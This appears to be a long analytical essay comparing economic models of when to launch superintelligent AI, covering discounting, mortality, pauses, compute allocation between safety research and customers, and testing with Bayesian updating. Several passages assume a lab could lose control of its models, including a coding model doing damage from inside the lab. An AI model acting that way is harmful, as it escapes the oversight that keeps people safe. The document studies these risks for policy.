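McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, took estimates of these dangers from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at one in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural disasters. These state risks add up to about 0.003 percent a year.

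The next table shows the best delay for humanity at this and higher hazards, again for a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Background hazard per year | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Delay if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 62 years | 419 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 79 years |
| 0.3% | 19 years | 0 |
| 1% | 8 years | 0 |

When safety progress is fast, the optimal delay is not very sensitive to the hazard. At low hazards, making the world ten times safer adds about 22 years to the delay. When progress is slow, whether it is best to launch immediately or wait for centuries can depend on the estimate of b.

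McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research (work on giving AI the goals its makers intend) would lower this by about one percentage point a year. That is about 300 times the yearly state risk. If state risks were the only other danger, he thought, humanity could wait 1,000 years without much added risk. His assumption of steady progress also makes the best delay less sensitive to b than it is in the table. If the risk fell by a point a year, then at any background hazard up to 1 percent it would be best to wait the full 50 years until the risk reached zero.

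Step risks from other technologies are much larger. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and one in 50 for other man-made dangers, or about 8 percent together. That is roughly 0.08 percent a year if spread evenly over the century, close to the 0.1 percent in Binder's example.

But a step risk comes when somebody takes the step, so spreading it evenly over time can give the wrong launch date. Suppose the only dangers apart from AI are the small state risks and a single new technology with an 8 percent chance of destroying humanity, which a well-behaved superintelligence would make safe. AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. If the technology will arrive in 20 years, the best plan is to launch the AI just before it, at a risk of 2.4 percent. If it will arrive in five years,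 the AI risk will still be 12 percent, so it is better to face the 8 percent danger without AI and go on waiting. Launching first becomes the better plan when the technology is more than about eight and a half years away.

McAleese discusses this kind of reordering and worries that rushing AI to get ahead of other dangers would leave too little time for alignment research. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well and speed up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. In the example, postponing the new technology from year 5 to year 20 would raise humanity's chance of survival from about 92 to 97.5 percent. He grants that the necessary international coordination may be hard.

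This assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers. If it only halved a hazard of 0.1 percent, the lifespan formula would apply to humanity as a whole, with 0.1 percent as m0 and 0.05 percent as m1, and the best delay would lengthen from 29 to about 36 years. The assumption that the hazard would otherwise continue forever matters more. A constant hazard eventually destroys humanity, so in Binder's model even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. If the other dangers were going to fade by themselves, with a total remaining risk of, say, 10 percent, launching an AI whose risk was stuck at 20 percent would never improve humanity's chance of survival.

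### When faster progress is safer

Whether the other dangers will fade depends partly on technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model (last revised in January 2026), the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The world has to pass through every level of technology, so the total risk depends on how long it spends at each. If a dangerous stage lasts 50 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. Moving through it twice as fast lowers the chance to 4.9 percent, even though the annual hazard stays the same.

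Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if the world is on its way to becoming safe. If it is not, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, whatever the speed of progress. Stopping is the worst choice for long-run survival, because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

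They also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As in Jones's model, people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Risk may then rise at first and later decline, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Formally, consumption is C = A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of its potential that society uses. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than α.

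Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. The hazard doubles if society takes the whole gain as consumption, but halves if society keeps consumption constant and spends the gain on safety. The hazard stays the same if consumption rises by about 41 percent and the rest of the gain goes to safety. Growth therefore allows society to reduce the hazard without consuming less, but only if it chooses to spend enough of the gain on safety.

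The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, he argued that the model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. The later version makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which answers part of the objection. But it still assumes that a planner can always achieve enough safety by giving up consumption, and nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence.

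The argument for speed is weaker for step risks. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, speed adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the December 2025 version of their paper that the safest growth rate may then be limited, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a commentary for business readers). In their abstract, they describe this rate as typically positive and possibly high.

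2PM goes further than the model does when it concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The basic result is about speeding up all technologies together, including vaccines, disease monitoring and others that make the world safer. Delaying the launch of one AI system while the rest of technology advances is a different policy, and the model does not rule it out.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which accelerating technology turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe, because safety measures improve with time, however fast technology advances. Binder's model is similar in that risk falls with each year of waiting. How much slowing down reduces risk depends on how AI becomes safer. If researchers mostly need years of work, launching sooner leaves them less time, but if they can learn little until more capable systems exist, slowing all development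 does little to help them.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch

Living people also face very different risks of death. With a starting risk from AI of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for the average person was 9.4 years. Someone expected to live only ten more years, because of age or illness, should want to wait only about four months, and someone expected to live five more years should want to launch at once.

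The constant death rate is badly misleading for young people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting at first. If that rate doubles every ten years, which roughly approximates ageing, the best delay for a 20-year-old is about 26 years. With the same starting risk and a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, the best delay for humanity is about 38 years.

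Poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, provided they share in the benefits. In the discounting model, an impatient person whose life would become ten times as good should want to launch sooner than one whose life would become only twice as good. Bostrom finds that poor countries' younger populations do not cancel this out, because people there still have fewer years left on average. That gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

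### Giving priority to the worse off

Many public policies give extra weight to people who are badly off. This reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone whose life is going worse. Bostrom argues that the best delay is shorter under this view, because the extra weight goes mainly to the people whom waiting would harm most.

In the timing model, giving extra weight to the sick has the same effect as raising the average death rate. Suppose a tenth of the population has a death rate of 5 percent a year and everyone else has a rate of 0.33 percent, for an average of 0.8 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and everyone counts equally, launching is better than waiting a little longer once the risk is below 6.4 percent. Counting the sick tenth twice as much as everyone else raises the weighted death rate to 1.2 percent and the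 threshold to 9.5 percent. Counting them five times as much raises the threshold to about 15 percent.

It is less clear who counts as worse off when people differ in age. One standard is having few years left, which gives older people's interests more weight and shortens the optimal delay further. Another is having lived few years so far, which favors the young and lengthens the delay. Bostrom rejects the second standard using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, when a single dose of a treatment would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a better claim to it.

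He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries, he expects people of about 80 to have the shortest total lives, because much older people have already lived longer and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. This standard therefore also tends to favour an earlier launch in rich countries, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die.

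### If a full life ends at about seventy

Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. On this view, a cure for ageing loses most of its value, and people over 70 have almost nothing to gain from a launch, while a failed launch would take valuable years from young people.

A 30-year-old with a 0.7 percent chance of dying each year until 70 has about a one in four chance of dying before then. If no year after 70 counts and life after launch is no better than now, launching immediately beats never launching only when the risk is below about 12 percent, instead of 97 percent. With a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about 25 years, compared with 13 years for the whole population with realistic death rates and no limit on the value of a long life. Much of the difference comes from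 leaving out older people, whose deaths are the main reason to hurry.

Bostrom expects the full cup view to lengthen the delay significantly, but this depends on how much better life would become. If life became twice as good, the 30-year-old's best delay would be only about 11 years, because each year of waiting uses up one of the limited years in which the improvement would count.

He rejects the view anyway, because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence against a limit at 70, but it can't show whether a life might be full at 200 or 500.

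### Caring about descendants and about humanity

Most people also care what happens to others. An old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom answers that young people love their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. If the old get extra weight because they are worse off, the people they care about also get some extra weight, which slightly lengthens the delay.

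Haggstrom objects that this covers only relationships among people now alive. He also cares about future generations, and the calculation does not reflect that. A forum commenter argued that, under the model, human extinction would not matter as long as everyone now alive could finish a happy life, and that earlier generations, had they followed it, would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. The commenter also thought most politicians would regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe even if it hurt nobody's health.

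Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one part of a more complicated morality, or as one faction in a "moral parliament" where different theories have votes. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Another commenter cited low birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents, when asked directly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Neither the birth rates nor the survey shows the indifference to extinction that the model requires.

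Even moderate concern for humanity's survival lengthens the best delay. In the earlier example of a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, with a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, the best delay rises from eight months to 1.2 years if the average person values humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life. It rises to 6.6 years if they value it as much as the 1,400 years they might gain themselves, and to about 21 years if they value it ten times as much as that. A person-affecting model could include this concern without giving any weight to people who don't yet exist, because it is a preference of people already alive.

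Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since Bostrom can always say that the recommendations follow from an assumption he does not hold, while readers take the paper as advice. The commenter likewise complained that Bostrom often states conclusions, such as the comparison with surgery, without repeating the assumption. Bostrom conceded that people would probably quote him carelessly. Bostrom has himself defended both long delays and short ones, and he saw the conflict early. In *Astronomical Waste*, he wrote that someone concerned only with existing people would have to weigh safety against speed, since rapid progress might be needed to keep those people alive.

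On the impersonal view, potential people count as much as living ones. If there are 10^23 potential people, the eight billion now alive hardly affect the sum. One commenter thought any moral theory that treats living people this way was not worth taking seriously, whatever the level of AI risk.

### Deaths caused and deaths allowed

Nobody has asked the world's population whether it wants to take this gamble, and Haggstrom's demand for majority consent would apply even if the calculation were correct. A defender of the model might answer that people are confused about what they want and would prefer an early launch if they weren't. Haggstrom calls this paternalism, and a particularly bad case of it when the launch has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom responds that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and that it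 is still useful to know which decision to push for.

Delay also leads to the deaths of people who did not agree to it. Forum commenters disagreed about whether this counts as harm. One compared a government that blocks AI development to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Another replied that the disease kills the patient, and that failing to speed up a cure is morally different from causing a death.

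The model can include that difference. Let a death caused by a failed launch count w times as much as a death from illness that an earlier launch would have prevented. The risk at which to launch then becomes

p* = (m0 − m1)/[w × (m0 + r)]

Giving deaths we cause twice the weight of deaths we allow halves the acceptable risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this adds about 6.6 years to any delay that was already above zero. In the standard example, the delay lengthens from 9.4 to 16 years and the risk at launch drops from 18.6 to 9.3 percent. A weight of ten lengthens the delay to about 31 years. Ordinary morality and most legal systems treat killing as worse than letting die, so the weight of one that Bostrom's model assumes gives a delay at the short end of the range.

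### What self-interested actors would accept

The people who control a launch may weigh only their own interests. Binder points out that a government or company is usually more concerned with its own survival than with humanity's, and that its survival is less secure. If a government threatened by nuclear war puts its hazard at 1 percent a year, then by the survival formula it should launch once the risk from launching falls to 8.7 percent, while humanity should wait until that risk falls to 0.9 percent.

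Binder concludes that publishing safety research could increase the danger from advanced AI. Suppose a new technique lowers the launch risk from 12 to 5 percent, which is low enough for the government to launch but still too high for humanity. Publishing the technique makes things worse if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first at a risk of 1 percent. But it makes the launch safer if the government would otherwise have launched about three years later, once ordinary progress had lowered the risk to 8.7 percent.

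## When in development a pause is worth most

Most of the calculations so far assume that safety research lowers risk at a steady rate. If researchers learn faster at some stages of development than at others, the value of a year's delay can depend heavily on when it happens. Bostrom and Gan have each modelled this, and their advice seems to conflict. Bostrom usually favours moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready to launch, and then pausing. Gan usually finds that a pause does most good about a year and a half earlier, before the most dangerous systems exist.

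### A burst of progress once the system exists

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody could launch a superintelligence, and Phase 2 is any further wait that decision-makers choose. During Phase 1, safety researchers can develop theory and study weaker systems, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. In his scenarios, their work removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk each year.

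Once the system exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions, modify it and use it in their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems. The table is for a system that would have a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe on the day it becomes available.

| Progress in Phase 2 | Length | Annual fall in risk | Risk at the end | Launch if risk is below |
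|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | 3% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| Moderate | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| Slow | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling | 53% |

The last column uses the discounting model's cut-off, p* = (1 − A/C) × B/(B + r), assuming Bostrom's 3 percent discount rate and that life is twice as good after launch. His own calculation also includes risk aversion over length of life (γ = 0.26), which lowers each cut-off by about a fifth to a quarter.

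The cut-off jumps whenever progress slows, so the best launch date often falls exactly at the end of a stage. In this example, the risk stays far above the 12 percent cut-off throughout the year of fast progress, so waiting is worthwhile. When that year ends, the cut-off rises to 37 percent. The risk is then 26 percent, so it is best to launch at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years.

Bostrom works through eight scenarios, which differ in the length of Phase 1 and in the rate of progress during Phase 1 and the moderate stage. The next table gives the best length of pause once the system exists. "Initial risk" means the risk at the start of Phase 1.

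| Length of Phase 1 | Annual progress | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| None | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
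| 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 10% | 0 | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 5% | 0 | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 10% | 0 | 0 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

At an initial risk of 1 percent, immediate launch is best in all eight cases. The pauses get shorter as Phase 1 gets longer, because research has already removed much of the risk by the time the system arrives. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, an initial risk of 99 percent falls to 12 percent after 20 years.

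Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst but no data on its size. The 70 percent rate and the 0.3 years are illustrative figures, and the short pauses in the table depend on them.

### When speeding up first is best

Bostrom then lets decision-makers shorten Phase 1 as well. Phase 1 takes some time in 42 of the combinations of scenario and initial risk. In 34 of those, the best launch date comes before the system would otherwise have existed.

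Suppose Phase 1 would normally last ten years, with 5 percent progress a year and an initial risk of 50 percent. If nobody can shorten it, the best plan is to launch after 11.3 years, at a risk of 16 percent. If Phase 1 can be skipped, the best plan is to skip it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. The ten extra years would raise the chance of success from 74 to 84 percent, but death and impatience would reduce the value of that success by 42 percent.

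The burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2 strengthens the case for hurrying through Phase 1. Research that cuts the risk by 5 percent a year removes 23 percent of it over five years of Phase 1, while the first 3.6 months of Phase 2 remove 30 percent. Bostrom sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach Phase 2 quickly and then take their time.

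Speeding up is less attractive when the initial risk is extreme. If Phase 1 would last five years and the initial risk is 80 percent or more, the best launch date is the same whether or not anyone can shorten that phase.

The calculation assumes that the full burst arrives however fast developers reach the finished system. That seems optimistic, since researchers with less time to develop tests and theory may learn less from that system. The calculation also assumes that the pause happens. In the ten-year example, a developer who skips Phase 1 and then fails to pause launches at a risk of 50 percent, compared with 30 percent after an ordinary Phase 1 and no pause. Anyone who speeds up development because of this model is therefore relying heavily on a later decision to pause.

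### If death rates change before launch

AI systems just short of superintelligence might change the death rate. Bostrom considers a fall in mortality at the start of Phase 2, from 2.5 percent a year to the 0.07 percent he otherwise expects only after a successful launch. He also considers a doubling to 5 percent. The table shows the effect of each change when the system already exists and the moderate stage has 5 percent progress.

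| Mortality during the pause | Discount rate | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

At a 3 percent discount rate, nearly abolishing death lengthens the best pause less than one might expect, because impatience already accounted for more than half of the loss from waiting. But for a more patient person who discounts at the economists' median rate of 0.5 percent, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would be about 36 years, even without risk aversion.

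Lower mortality can justify a longer wait for advanced AI even before mortality falls, as long as people expect it to fall. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then result in about as many deaths as waiting just under ten years does now.

He thinks a sudden change is more likely to be for the worse, because cures would arrive slowly. Near-superintelligent systems, however, could quickly spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a war. He sees this as another reason to keep the final pause short.

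### Gan's model of the last 18 months

Gan focuses on what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, the last stage of development, when AI does much of the research itself. This period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can fully automate software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task.

In this scenario, a lab divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, which makes the AI models stronger, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress starts slowly and becomes extremely fast. Half of the total gain in capability comes in the last three months.

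Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later danger. The hazard of catastrophe is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of using a model at the current capability, and k is the step hazard of gaining each unit of capability. Both rise as models improve. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

At the usual 5 percent share of compute, a month of safety research adds σ = 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If safety research instead gets a share s, the monthly gain is

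m = σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from watching its own models. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so even giving safety research all of the compute would multiply learning by only 2.7.

The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The Project supposes that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a system of outside safety reviews would lower the chance to about 40 percent. Gan treats those reviews as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and gets the 8.3 percent by working out how productive safety research must be for such a pause to have that effect. The model can't show that a year's pause would help this much, because Gan assumed it, but it can compare pauses at different dates.

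### The value of a month

Suppose the lab stops improving its models for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Three quantities determine whether the month was worthwhile:

- m is the safety knowledge the lab gains during the month.
- A is the total hazard still ahead, added up from now to the end of the takeoff period.
- w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for the month.

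The new knowledge lowers all later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves m × A. The extra month of exposure adds w. The net value of the month is

v = mA − w

A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(0.25), or 1.386. The value of a month at the start is therefore 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A one-month pause at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

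Gan's formulas give these values for later dates, with safety research at its usual share of compute.

| Month | Hazard saved (mA) | Exposure while waiting (w) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause turns negative at month 15.9. Research is still useful then because about two thirds of the danger lies ahead, but the model the lab would keep using during the pause is already so dangerous that another month of use does more harm than the research does good. Moving the idle research compute into safety work keeps a pause worthwhile until month 16.7. Giving all the compute to customers makes a pause harmful sooner, from month 14.8.

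A longer pause has a much larger effect. If the lab stops for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' compute into safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

### Two conditions that favour waiting

Gan tests whether a later pause could do better if stronger models made safety research more productive, or if knowledge about early models became less useful as AI changed. The pause again lasts a year, and the idle research compute goes to safety research.

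| Productivity at the end, relative to the start | Early knowledge that stays useful to the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause is clearly worthwhile only if safety research becomes more productive over time and early safety knowledge fades. If the knowledge lasts, a year of safety work at the start removes 89 percent of later hazard, leaving little for more productive research to remove. Waiting also leaves the lab unprotected in the meantime.

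That reasoning is weaker for short pauses. When Gan's method is applied to a one-month pause, a threefold rise in productivity is enough by itself to move the best start to about month 11, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about half a percentage point more than pausing immediately. The length of the takeoff period also matters. If it lasts 36 months, fading knowledge alone moves the best start of a year-long pause from month 2 to month 21, for a gain of about one percentage point. With both changes, the best start is month 26 and the gain is about six points.

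In the 18-month scenario, pausing too late raises the risk more than pausing too early. If knowledge fades and productivity rises, starting the pause immediately instead of in month 9 raises the risk by about three percentage points. If neither happens, waiting until month 9 raises it to about 24 percent, from 15. Someone who doesn't know which case applies has good reason to pause early.

### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

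Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about when the danger arises. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so a finished system does no harm while researchers study it, and all of the AI risk remains until launch. In Gan's formula, this means w is zero and A stays the same until launch, so the value of a month depends only on m. The best time to pause is therefore when safety research is most productive, which Bostrom takes to be just after the system first exists.

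In Gan's model, the lab could lose control of its models at any time during development, but the danger ends once the final system exists, so Bostrom's pause would begin too late to prevent anything. Gan's baseline relies on the hope that a top system still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continued after the final system was built, late research would be worth more.

Some of the risk seems to arise before deployment and some after. A lab with an Automated Coder would presumably use it for its own research long before public release, and a model that writes a lab's code could do damage from inside the lab. That supports Gan's view that pausing before deployment isn't safe in itself. But wide deployment would give a misaligned system far more opportunities to do harm, which supports Bostrom's decision to place much of the risk at that stage. The balance depends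 heavily on how well labs can contain their strongest models. If containment is reliable, w is small and a late pause has little downside.

Gan and Bostrom also mean different things by "early". Gan's rate of safety progress, 8.3 percent a month, comes to 64 percent a year, which is close to the 70 percent Bostrom assumes for his burst and far above the 5 or 10 percent he assumes for Phase 1. In effect, Gan's burst begins with the Automated Coder and lasts for the whole takeoff. An early pause in Gan's model therefore starts when researchers already have a very capable system to study. Gan's result doesn't support a pause ten years before that, and Bostrom's model counts against one.

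Counting ordinary deaths would do little to reconcile them, because by Bostrom's figures about 0.2 percent of people die each month no matter when the pause happens.

Evidence on the remaining assumptions is thin. Dario Amodei has argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which fits Bostrom's expectation of faster progress with better systems to study, but, as Gan points out, this doesn't give regulators a number they could use. Gan chose the threefold rise and the loss of half of early knowledge as values to test. Labs could start to measure both by checking how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next, and by comparing what the same amount of research achieves on older and newer models. The results would favour pausing early if old methods keep working, and pausing later if they mostly fail and work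 on new models is much more productive.

### Late slowdowns and pauses that teach nothing

Gan also compares rules across ten versions of the safety technology, with each rule limited to a year's delay. One rule is a pause that moves research compute into safety work. Another slows development mostly near the end, by requiring the lab to do its AI research with older models. In the main scenario, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points and the late slowdown lowers it by 7. The pause does better in all ten versions. The late slowdown helps most when safety research becomes more productive as compute grows (36 points) and when danger continues after the takeoff period (30 points). But it raises the risk by 12 points when safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main scenario.

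An early pause can help in this model even if researchers learn nothing during it. The lab's compute quadruples during a year-long pause, so the lab later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels of capability. For this reason alone, a pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

This benefit is doubtful because it depends on rapid progress being no more dangerous per step than slow progress. Bostrom lists the same surge of accumulated computing power among the ways a pause could backfire. If people have less time to notice and correct problems during the surge, the pause could increase the risk.

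### Taking compute from customers instead

A lab can also do more safety research without slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but people get less use of AI in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to each model.

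Gan lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. At a constant rate, that frees enough compute to raise safety research from 5 to about 15 percent of the total. Shifting more of the compute to safety early works better, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger and customers get more value from compute once the models are better. This early emphasis lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version of the scenario that starts with a lower risk. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

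These are large gains for a policy with no delay, but a 51 percent risk is still far above the 15 percent that a year-long pause at the start achieves in the earlier paper. Much of the gap is due to diminishing returns, since nearly tripling the share of compute for safety research speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. A pause also gives researchers an extra year. But customers give up more under the pause, because every improvement reaches them a year late.

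Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the compute freed from research can serve customers once the final system exists. Gan compares the two sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of lost services. If all the freed compute can go to customers, the figure is 0.084 for taking compute from customers and 0.062 for taking it from capability research. Slowing research does worse in this case because it delays when customers receive the freed compute. If none of that compute can serve customers, perhaps because the lab built it for training, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111 and it becomes the better source. The two sources are equal when customers would get 63.5 percent of all compute after completion.

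The answer also depends on how labs divide their compute now, and Gan's starting shares may be wrong. Gan assumes 45 percent goes to customers, but one leading lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to things other than paying customers. With so much compute already in research, moving some of it to safety slows development less. On those figures, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute freed from that research. The best way to expand safety research would therefore include some slowing down after all.

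## Learning whether the technology is dangerous

Most of the models so far assume that the probability of catastrophe is known and that safety work lowers it. In practice nobody knows the probability, so a delay can also help by revealing it. Unlike repairs, testing does not itself make a system safer, so a year of testing is worth the wait only if the result could change what people do next.

### Postponing a launch for a test

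Suppose an AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or certain to kill everyone, and a year-long test would show which. If it is dangerous, a ten-year redesign would cut the risk that it kills everyone to 20 percent. The table gives the average remaining lifespan of people alive today, using Bostrom's death rates without discounting.

| Plan | Average further life |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 years |
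| Wait a year without testing, then launch | 684 years |
| Test for a year, launch if safe, never launch if dangerous | 703 years |
| Redesign for ten years without testing, then launch | 990 years |
| Test for a year, launch if safe, redesign if dangerous | 1,113 years |

Because a launch cannot be undone, postponing it has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. In the third row, the test adds 19 years and the delay takes away 16, so testing barely beats launching now. The gain is small because the only response to bad news is never to launch, which leaves people with an average of 40 years. When a redesign is possible, the test adds 123 years to the best plan without a test, mainly because a system that is already safe can launch without a decade of redesign.

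The best plan is therefore to launch after one year if the news is good and after 11 years if it is bad.

The same test is worth far more for humanity's survival. If the other dangers carry a total risk of 10 percent without AI, launching now gives humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving. Testing first, and never launching a dangerous system, raises that chance to about 95 percent.

An inaccurate test can be useless because neither result would change the decision. If a test is right four times out of five, a bad result raises the chance of danger from 50 to 80 percent. On these figures, living people should still launch if they have no option to redesign, because a 20 percent chance of living 1,400 years is better than living 40 years without the technology. They should also launch after a good result, so the year of testing only delays the launch.

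### Seven possible levels of risk

Bostrom adds imperfect tests of this kind to his model of a pause after the system exists. Before any tests, the starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk passes 60 percent of the time.

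If the system already exists, the first test comes after about ten weeks. Researchers then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each risk level. They multiply the earlier probability by the chance that a system at that level would produce the observed result, then divide by the overall chance of that result. If the system passes, the probability that it has the lowest risk level becomes (1/7 × 0.992)/0.6, or 23.6 percent.

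| Starting risk | Risk at first test | Probability before test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

The average risk at the time of the test is 40 percent. Passing the test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and failing raises it to 64 percent.

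Bostrom finds the best rule by backward induction, starting at a distant final date and working back in steps of about 18 days. At each date, for each possible set of beliefs, he compares launching at once with waiting one more step, allowing for what the next test might show. He can calculate the value of waiting because he has already solved the later dates.

In one case, the system already exists and its risk falls by 5 percent a year once the early period of fast progress ends, after 1.3 years. By then, researchers have run two tests. If the system passes both, which happens 49 percent of the time, the average risk is 11 percent and it is best to launch. After any other combination of results, the average risk is between 35 and 46 percent and it is best to keep working. The expected delay ranges from 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1 percent to 8.9 years for one with an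 initial risk of 99 percent.

The next table compares the best rule with the best fixed pause when there are no tests, for all eight of Bostrom's scenarios.

| Research before the system exists | Annual progress | Average pause, no tests | Average pause, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
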